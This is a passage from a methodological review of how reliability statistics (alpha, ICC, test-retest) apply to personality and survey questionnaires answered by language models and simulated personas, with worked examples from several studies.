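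The share of 81 to 90 per cent depends on how much the models differ in the trait. Developers train most chat models towards a similar helpful character. If this gives them similar trait levels, even a moderate bias will account for most of the variance between them. A high share shows that the models differ mainly in bias, not that any one model lacks the trait.

The same reasoning weakens one step in Meyer and colleagues' paper, the claim that a tendency to give socially desirable answers would appear as trait variance. That is true only if models have the tendency to different degrees. If all models shared it equally, it would shift their average trait score without changing the variance. The models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, which is some evidence against a strong shared tendency.

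The title also claims more than the results support for balanced inventories. If the bias-led group from the invented example answered a 60-item scale with 33 forward and 27 reverse-keyed items, the mix in the IPIP-NEO's Neuroticism scale, the forward and reverse averages would correlate at +0.64, close to the +0.68 in the real models. The average correlation between items would be only 0.07, but alpha would be 0.82, and about 85 per cent of the variance in the total score would come from the trait and 4 per cent from bias. The noise variance is invented, so the real figures could be lower. Still, a balanced score can be usable even when the forward–reverse correlation is positive, and Meyer and colleagues themselves recommend balanced instruments.

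Stronger models seem to be less biased. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so for Agreeableness and Neuroticism. Their bias was as large as the median person's on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, and about twice as large on Openness and Extraversion. Among the open models, model size correlated only weakly with the amount of bias (between −0.14 and −0.25), and the correlation was not significant for any trait.

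Meyer and colleagues add that even the proprietary models are consistently more biased than "the average human". They get this benchmark by averaging people's answers, which removes noise but also cancels the biases of people who lean in opposite directions. The median person is the fairer comparison. The proprietary models' correlations were positive, though weaker than the open models' and outside the range typical of people. However, ten proprietary models are too few to estimate a correlation with any confidence.

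### Why the result may not carry over to personas

When one model plays every persona, the model's own response bias is the same for each persona. It shifts the average scores but adds no variance between personas, so it can't raise or lower alpha. Response bias affects alpha only if it changes from one persona to the next, as it might if the model made cheerful characters agree with everything.

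Even then, the personas may differ so much in the trait that the response bias is hidden. In the invented example, a bias variance of 0.25 and a trait variance of 0.05 give a forward–reverse correlation of +0.64 on a 60-item scale. If the rows are personas with a trait variance of 0.60 and the same bias variance, the correlation becomes −0.41.

Published alphas provide indirect evidence. Serapio-García and colleagues also used the 300-item IPIP-NEO, and with persona prompts they found alphas of at least 0.95 for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o. If 40 per cent of a 60-item scale is reverse-keyed, directional bias alone could produce an alpha of at most about 0.59, even without noise. With an even split, its contribution to alpha would be negative. So bias of this kind can't be the main source of those two models' consistency.

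A habit of responding remains a plausible explanation for consistent answers from weaker models, such as PaLM 62B and those that Sühr and colleagues found answered ordinary and reverse-keyed items in much the same way.

A stereotype is harder to detect because it passes the forward–reverse test. A model that portrays a librarian as shy in every respect will disagree with "I am talkative" and agree with "I am quiet". These answers are perfectly consistent, but a real librarian's would probably be less uniform.

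### The same alpha with half the variance

In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) compared personas with people on 14 statements about digital skills from a Korean national survey. Seven statements concern personal computers and seven concern mobile devices, and each has four answer options, from "not at all" to "very much". The human sample had 6,245 adults. The researchers drew 1,300 personas with the same mix of age, education, region and sex, and GPT-OSS-120B answered for each persona, with one statement per call at temperature 1.

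| | Computer: people | Computer: personas | Mobile: people | Mobile: personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.965 | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| Sum of item variances, relative to people | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Variance of total scores, relative to people | 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Answers in the lowest category | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Respondents who chose it for every item | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |

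For people's computer skills, an alpha of 0.965 on seven items implies that the sum of the item variances is about 0.173 times the variance of the totals. Among the personas, the sum was 0.45 times as large as among people and the variance of the totals was 0.41 times as large, so the ratio rose only to 0.190 and alpha fell only to about 0.945. On the mobile items, both the sum of the item variances and the variance of the totals halved, so alpha hardly changed.

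A group that covers a narrower range should normally have a lower alpha. When Song and Hong simulated groups with the same average and spread as the personas but as much randomness as people's answers, alpha dropped by about 0.055 on both scales. For the personas themselves, it dropped by only 0.021 and 0.001, because the model's answers were also less random than people's. When the model answered three times for the same 200 personas, each persona's scores varied only a little over a third as much as a statistical model fitted to the human data predicts.

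The personas also seem too consistent given how little information the model had about them. In the human sample, the four matching characteristics explain about 56 per cent of the variance in total computer scores and 55 per cent in mobile scores. If these characteristics affect all seven items about equally, a perfect simulator given only this information and answering each item separately would have an alpha of about 0.86 for computers and 0.82 for mobile devices. The personas reached 0.94 on both. Their descriptions also included an occupation and short life stories, which could justify a somewhat higher value, but only 29 per cent of the descriptions mentioned any digital device or service. The model probably inferred a general level of skill from a few facts about each person and applied it to nearly every item.

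The model's rare use of the lowest category looks more like a habit of responding. In a follow-up, Song and Hong added facts about internet use to 400 personas, including 25 described as not having been online in the past month. Even with this fact, the model answered "not at all" to only 17 per cent of the computer items for these 25, and "not really" to 75 per cent. Among the 374 people who had reported the same thing, 78 per cent of the answers were "not at all". Reversing the order of the categories did not raise the use of the lowest category above half a per cent, and neither did removing an instruction against stereotypes.

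Alpha can't reveal a habit like this, because the habit affects all the personas in much the same way. Forward and reverse-worded statements can't be compared either, since all 14 statements begin with "I can". The practical effect could be considerable. A test developer who relied on the personas would merge the two lowest categories, which would raise the share of people at the very bottom of the computer scale from 14 to 26 per cent in the human data.

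### Separating correlation from variance

If all items have the same variance, alpha for k items depends only on r, their average correlation:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* reports the variance separately because it has cancelled out. The researchers built two versions of about 270 simulated Americans. They gave one version seven demographic facts about a real survey respondent, and the other the same facts plus that respondent's answers to an average of 465 other survey questions. Both versions completed four scales from an earlier study of retirement saving that had reported alphas for 270 working adults.

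| Scale | Alpha, people | Demographic version: alpha / r / item variance | Survey version: alpha / r / item variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future time perspective | 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.54 / 0.15 / 1.21 |
| Knowledge of retirement planning | 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.62 / 0.80 | 0.92 / 0.64 / 1.15 |
| Financial risk tolerance | 0.83 | 0.81 / 0.48 / 1.26 | 0.61 / 0.29 / 1.19 |
| Retirement saving | 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.75 / 1.32 | 0.95 / 0.78 / 1.85 |

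The knowledge scale is the clearest example. Its two versions have almost the same alpha and average correlation, but the survey version has 44 per cent more item variance. On the future time perspective scale, the survey version has nearly twice the item variance but a lower alpha, because its items correlate less.

The demographic version resembles people more closely if alpha is the only criterion. Some of the evidence fits the paper's explanation that this version's answers are stereotyped and cover a narrow range. On future time perspective, the ten most common sets of answers accounted for 32 per cent of respondents in the demographic version and 9 per cent in the survey version. But the demographic version has slightly more item variance on risk tolerance, so its range isn't narrow on every measure. The original participants' individual answers were unavailable, so nobody can tell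 which version's variances are realistic.

Four of the six items on the future time perspective scale are reverse-keyed, while the other three scales have no reverse-keyed items. Response bias could therefore have lowered alpha on the future time perspective scale and raised it on the others.

### A test for persona data

To separate these explanations, researchers would need personas based on real people who have completed a balanced inventory. They could write each persona from other information about the person, such as an interview. They could then have several models answer the inventory for every persona, with separate calls and repeated runs.

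Within each model, researchers would correlate the personas' average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. A positive correlation would mean that the personas differ mainly in response bias. A negative correlation would suggest that they differ mainly in the trait they portray, but researchers should also report the two variances, because a few extreme characters can make the correlation negative even when the bias is large. Where no balanced inventory exists, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half the items, though they describe this as untested.

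Researchers need people's own answers to detect whether a model has stereotyped them. If the model has reduced each person to a type, the personas' answers will correlate more strongly across items than the people's answers do, and they will vary less. The personas will also lack lasting peculiarities on single items, such as a sociable person's dislike of parties. Researchers can distinguish such peculiarities from chance by running each persona repeatedly and retesting the people.

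Finally, each persona's score should predict the score of the person it describes better than demographic facts alone do. If a persona sample met all these conditions, we could reasonably interpret its alpha as consistency in the portrayed trait. If the forward–reverse correlation were negative but the item correlations were too high and the predictions poor, the alpha would reflect the model's stereotypes.

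## Which coefficients can be compared with human norms?

Even an alpha that reflects a portrayed trait may not be comparable with a published human alpha. Researchers often compare the two, as Kocielnik and colleagues did with their values from American students, and a close match looks like evidence that models answer as people do. Readers can't judge whether it is without knowing how the human alpha was obtained.

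### What a human norm contains

Soto and John reported retest correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for the five traits in their BFI-2. The true variance in these figures includes every lasting difference between the people tested. Two nurses of the same age in the same town may differ in extraversion for reasons that would not appear in any short description of them, and if the difference lasts, it raises the correlation.

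The error includes the effects of mood, tiredness and misread items. It also includes real changes over the eight weeks, since some people change jobs or fall ill in that time and their scores may change as a result. People can remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which raises the correlation.

A published alpha comes from a single sitting, but it still belongs to a particular group at a particular time. The human data in *Plausible but Not Valid* come from 263 Lithuanian employees who completed a questionnaire on attitudes to organizational change in March and April 2020. Their responses gave an alpha of 0.92, high for this questionnaire. The paper suggests that the first COVID-19 lockdown had made people's attitudes to change unusually salient and coherent. The same employees might have produced a lower alpha a year earlier.

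### Correcting for spread

The easiest difference to allow for is the spread of the scores. If the error variance stays the same when the respondents change, then

new reliability = 1 − old variance × (1 − old reliability) / new variance

Suppose a scale has a standard deviation of 0.7 points in people and a reliability of 0.85. Its error variance is 0.49 × 0.15 = 0.0735. If the rows are models whose scores have the same error variance but a standard deviation of only 0.3, the expected reliability is 1 − 0.0735/0.09 = 0.18. The standard error of measurement is the square root of 0.0735, or 0.27 points, in both groups. Someone who saw only the two coefficients would conclude that the scale works far worse for models, although scores are equally precise in both groups.

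Real data show the same effect. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built personas from European Social Survey respondents, using 31 facts about each person, such as country, age, health and personal values. GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions three times for each of 1,000 of these personas, in separate calls. The average ICC was 0.825.

The next table shows four of the questions. Each variance is divided by the variance among the matched people, so a total of 1 would mean that the personas' answers varied as much as the people's. The last column uses the correction above to estimate what the ICC would be if the total were 1.

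| Question | Identical answers in two calls | Total variance | Variance between calls | ICC | ICC at human spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | 92.1% | 0.128 | 0.045 | 0.645 | 0.96 |
| Loyalty to leaders | 73.6% | 1.204 | 0.263 | 0.781 | 0.74 |
| Obedience in children | 80.4% | 1.467 | 0.186 | 0.873 | 0.81 |
| Life satisfaction | 72.5% | 0.471 | 0.035 | 0.926 | 0.97 |

Interest in politics has the lowest ICC of the 15 questions and the highest rate of identical answers. In the main study, GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 88.6 per cent of personas, so the personas differed little. Answers about loyalty to leaders had almost six times as much variance between calls, but a higher ICC because the personas differed more. When the ICC is calculated using the spread of human answers, interest in politics has the higher ICC of the two.

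The correction assumes that the error variance is the same for the new respondents, which may not be true. A model that nearly always chooses the same option shows little variation between calls, and if it used more of the scale, its answers would probably vary more. The 0.96 for political interest is therefore likely to be too high. The formula gives a negative result when the new variance is smaller than the old error variance. In that case the error variance can't have stayed the same, and the researcher has to estimate it from the new respondents.

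### Four meanings of test-retest

Papers on language models use "test-retest" for several calculations, and only some of them resemble the human one.

If a researcher gives one model the same test twice, the two total scores show how much its result changed, but they aren't enough to compute a correlation. If the researcher tests many models twice, the correlation across models shows whether they keep their relative positions, as the human test-retest coefficient does for people.

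When the same persona is called twice, it supplies a pair of scores, so the coefficient is calculated as it is for a human retest. But the second call starts from the same description as the first, with no memory of the first call and no intervening experience. The error comes from random sampling and, if the questionnaire is given in one conversation, from drift within that conversation. This resembles Lazarsfeld's thought experiment, in which Mr Brown is asked the same question repeatedly and brainwashed after each answer, more than a human retest after eight weeks.

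A researcher can correlate two passes across items, pairing each answer in one pass with the answer to the same item in the other. This correlation can be high merely because items differ in their average answers, a source of agreement that human retest norms don't contain. Suppose those averages have a variance of 1.0 and each answer has independent noise with a variance of 0.40. Two passes by one model will then correlate at 1.0/1.4 = 0.71, even though repeated runs of that model have an expected alpha of zero. Two strangers' answers would also correlate positively, because most people agree more with "I am helpful" than with "I start quarrels".

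*Plausible but Not Valid* reports a correlation of this kind alongside the ICCs for its 30 personas. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the correlation across items was 0.88 and the ICC across personas was 0.67. For DeepSeek 3.2, the values were 0.74 and 0.52. Of the 68 items, 17 had a seven-point scale and the rest had a five-point scale. This mix of scales probably raised the correlation across items further.

Giving the same test on two dates comes closest in form to the human procedure, but people change separately, whereas a model update can change all of the model's personas at once. If the update raises all the scores equally, the correlation across personas doesn't fall, but an ICC that counts such shifts as error does. If the weights and software are fixed, waiting eight weeks between tests is no different from waiting a minute.

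Researchers can check whether a model has been updated by comparing agreement between answers from different dates with agreement between answers from calls made together. When Suchecki and Florès repeated their questions in a later experiment, 69.9 per cent of GPT-5-mini's answers matched those from the main study. Repeated calls in their retest agreed 70.5 per cent of the time, so they had no sign that the model had changed.

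### Seven models on two dates

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, made an early attempt to apply psychometric standards to retests, and their study shows how much the choice of rows matters. They gave seven models a set of questionnaires twice, five days apart. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and the other six, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, in June 2024. They told the models to pretend to be human, and they report that no model was updated between its two tests.

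Earlier researchers had mostly reported that the standard deviations between repeats were small. Bodroža and colleagues objected that this offers no clear criterion for judging stability. They instead calculated ICCs within each model, treating the items of a scale as the things being rated and the two dates as the raters. By their criterion, Llama 3 had acceptable agreement on 17 of 21 scales, GPT-4 on six and Gemini on five.

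These ICCs describe agreement across items and can be badly misleading about whether a model's score changed. GPT-4 scored 3.67 for Conscientiousness on both dates, but its ICC was 0.00. Gemini had an ICC of 0.91 on the same scale, although the published standard deviation implies that its score moved by 0.75 points, almost a full human standard deviation. The ICC was probably so high because Bodroža and colleagues used the answers before reverse-scoring. Without reverse-scoring, a conscientious respondent gives high numbers to some items and low numbers to others, which adds a lot of variance between items.

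Their published means and standard deviations can also be used for a calculation much closer to the human one, with the seven models as respondents. The table gives the results for four BFI-2 traits. The human standard deviations come from the internet sample that Bodroža and colleagues used as a norm. The human standard errors assume a retest correlation between 0.76 and 0.84 for every trait. They are approximate because the correlations and standard deviations may come from different people.

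| Trait | SD, people | SD, models | Standard error, people | Standard error, models | ICC across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.32–0.39 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Agreeableness | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.26–0.31 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.31–0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Negative emotionality | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.35–0.43 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The models' ICCs were about as high as people's on extraversion and agreeableness and much lower on the other two traits, but their standard errors were smaller than people's on all four. If the models had differed from one another as much as people do, with the same errors, their ICCs would have been between 0.90 and 0.97.

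Seven models are too few for precise coefficients. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.97 for extraversion and from about −0.5 to 0.8 for negative emotionality. The models are also old, and the retest interval was five days instead of eight weeks. Still, the calculation shows why the small standard deviations in earlier studies were useful. They lacked a conventional threshold, but they could be compared with human measurement error in scale points without a population of models.

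### Personas that exceed the human figure

*Plausible but Not Valid* compares its persona retests with an ICC of 0.78 pooled from published human retests. It found that 23 of 31 models reached this value, and concludes that most of the models are at least as consistent on a retest as people are.

The conclusion goes too far. The human figure includes changes in people between sittings, whereas a persona is given its entire description again each time, so its answers should be more repeatable than a person's. A value well below 0.78, such as DeepSeek 3.2's 0.52, is more informative, though it could come from personas that are too alike rather than from unusually noisy answers.

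One item from the study illustrates both problems. GPT-5.4 Mini answered 2 to "I don't like changes" in 552 of 560 calls, yet the published figures imply an ICC of only about 0.3 for this item. Across all the models, answers for the same persona had an average standard deviation of 0.21 points. The personas' average answers had a standard deviation of 0.55, compared with 0.83 among the 30 people on whom the personas were based.

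The personas' answers also tended not to match those people's. The researchers correlated each model's average persona answers with the real people's answers, and the mean correlation across models was 0.05. The models relied heavily on one field in the description, how personally relevant the respondent found the changes at work. Its correlation with the item was −0.72 for the models and −0.14 for people. A model that relies too heavily on the same field every time will have a high retest coefficient, even if its answers don't match people's.

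Suchecki and Florès found a similar gap between repeatability and accuracy. GPT-5-mini's answers correlated at only 0.26 with those of the matched individuals. A regression trained on human answers reached 0.44 using the same 31 facts, so missing information explains only part of the shortfall. The variance between GPT-5-mini's calls was only 12 per cent of the variance in people's answers that those facts left unexplained. That unexplained variance includes lasting differences between people as well as error, and repeated calls can't recreate those differences.

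The paper uses the model's ICCs to correct for noise when comparing how predictable the answers of models and people are. The survey had no human retest, so the paper tries a range of assumed human reliabilities from 0.5 to 1. Because the model's ICC and human reliability are not identical measurements, as the paper acknowledges, a range is more defensible than a single human norm.

Alpha can also exceed the human value, as it did in 79 per cent of combinations of model and subscale in *Plausible but Not Valid*, where the median difference was 0.05. The median model's item standard deviations were about half of people's on the work-performance and work-engagement questionnaires. This narrower range alone would lower alpha, although the paper says that it inflates alpha. The models' answers must therefore also have contained much less independent noise than people's, as with the digital-skills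 personas. The models answered all 68 items in one call, so earlier answers may have helped make later ones consistent.

A close match in alpha is weak evidence that a model answers like a human. On the attitudes-to-change questionnaire, every model's alpha was within 0.08 of the human 0.92, but so was that of a purely statistical generator that copied the distributions and correlations in other people's answers. Classifiers could also distinguish every model's respondents from real people almost perfectly.

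### What each respondent unit allows

The table sets out the closest human counterpart to each respondent unit and what a researcher can reasonably compare.

| What fills a row | Closest human counterpart | Reasonable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model | One person tested repeatedly without memory | Size of error in scale points |
| Parameter grid | One person questioned under varied conditions | Size of the changes in scale points |
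| Invented personas | No particular sample of people | Standard error; coefficients only with both spreads reported |
| Personas based on real people | Those same people | Alpha, item variances, retests and individual scores |
| Different models | A sample of people, but from an undefined population | Retest correlation across models, with both spreads reported |
| One model as a single respondent | One person | Its score against the human mean and standard deviation |

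An alpha near zero from runs of one model should not be compared with a human alpha of 0.85, because all the runs come from one respondent. Standard errors can be compared instead, although the human error also includes the effects of moods and events that a model doesn't have. Standard errors can also be compared for runs across a parameter grid if the settings have little effect on the scores. If the settings do matter, the spread in scores shows how sensitive the model is to them, and personality questionnaires have no standard human norm for that sensitivity.

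The researcher chooses much of the variation among invented personas, so a coefficient that matches the human one means little on its own. Matching the human standard deviation as well removes one obstacle to the comparison, but the personas are still not a sample of the population.

Personas based on real people allow the strongest comparison, because researchers can give the personas and the people the same questionnaire and compute the coefficients in the same way. They can also retest the people after eight weeks. Retesting the personas would show how noisy the model's answers are, and retesting the people would show how stable theirs are. The correlation between personas and people would show whether the personas' stable answers match those of the people they are based on.

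Treating different models as the respondents comes closest to the human design. But a retest correlation of 0.80 in both groups doesn't mean that the scores are equally precise, and the correlation for models could change when someone adds a few small or unusual models to the sample.

A single model can't have a reliability coefficient like those computed for people, but its score can be compared with the distribution of human scores. In the study by Bodroža and colleagues, GPT-4o's average Conscientiousness score was 4.21. The human mean was 3.43 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so GPT-4o would be at about the 84th percentile if people's scores are normally distributed. The study classified a model as different from people if its score was more than one standard deviation from the human mean. GPT-4o exceeded this limit by only 0.01 points, while Mixtral's 4.13 counted as average. Reporting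 the percentile and the standard error would be more informative than this classification. The comparison also assumes that the questionnaire measures the same thing in models and people, which might not be true if there is a response bias.

### What a paper needs to report

A reader can make these comparisons only if the paper describes how it produced the coefficient. At a minimum, it should report:

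- **The rows.** The paper should specify whether each row is a run, a persona or a model, and how many distinct personas or models there are. For a retest, it should also say whether the correlation runs across respondents or items, how much time passed, and which version of each model answered.
- **The spread.** This means the standard deviation of the scale scores and the item variances, next to the human values if the paper uses a norm. The standard error of measurement then follows from the coefficient.
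- **The number of runs averaged in each row.** Human norms usually describe one sitting. Bodroža and colleagues judged agreement by an ICC for the average of two tests, which raised GPT-4o's value for honesty–humility from 0.54 to 0.70. By the same reasoning, a human retest correlation of 0.80 would become 0.89.
- **One conversation or several.** In *Plausible but Not Valid*, dividing the questionnaire among three calls instead of one shifted the subscale scores of five models by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations of the paired differences. With 12 calls, the average shift for Llama 4 Maverick was 1.26.

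Researchers who want to generalize over wordings or personas also need the separate variance components that generalizability theory provides.

A short statement can cover most of this, such as: "Alpha was 0.85 across 50 models, with one run per model and each item in a separate call. Scale scores had a standard deviation of 0.30 points, compared with 0.70 in the human sample." If the human alpha is also 0.85, a reader can work out that the standard error of measurement is 0.12 points for the models and 0.27 for people, even though the coefficients are equal.
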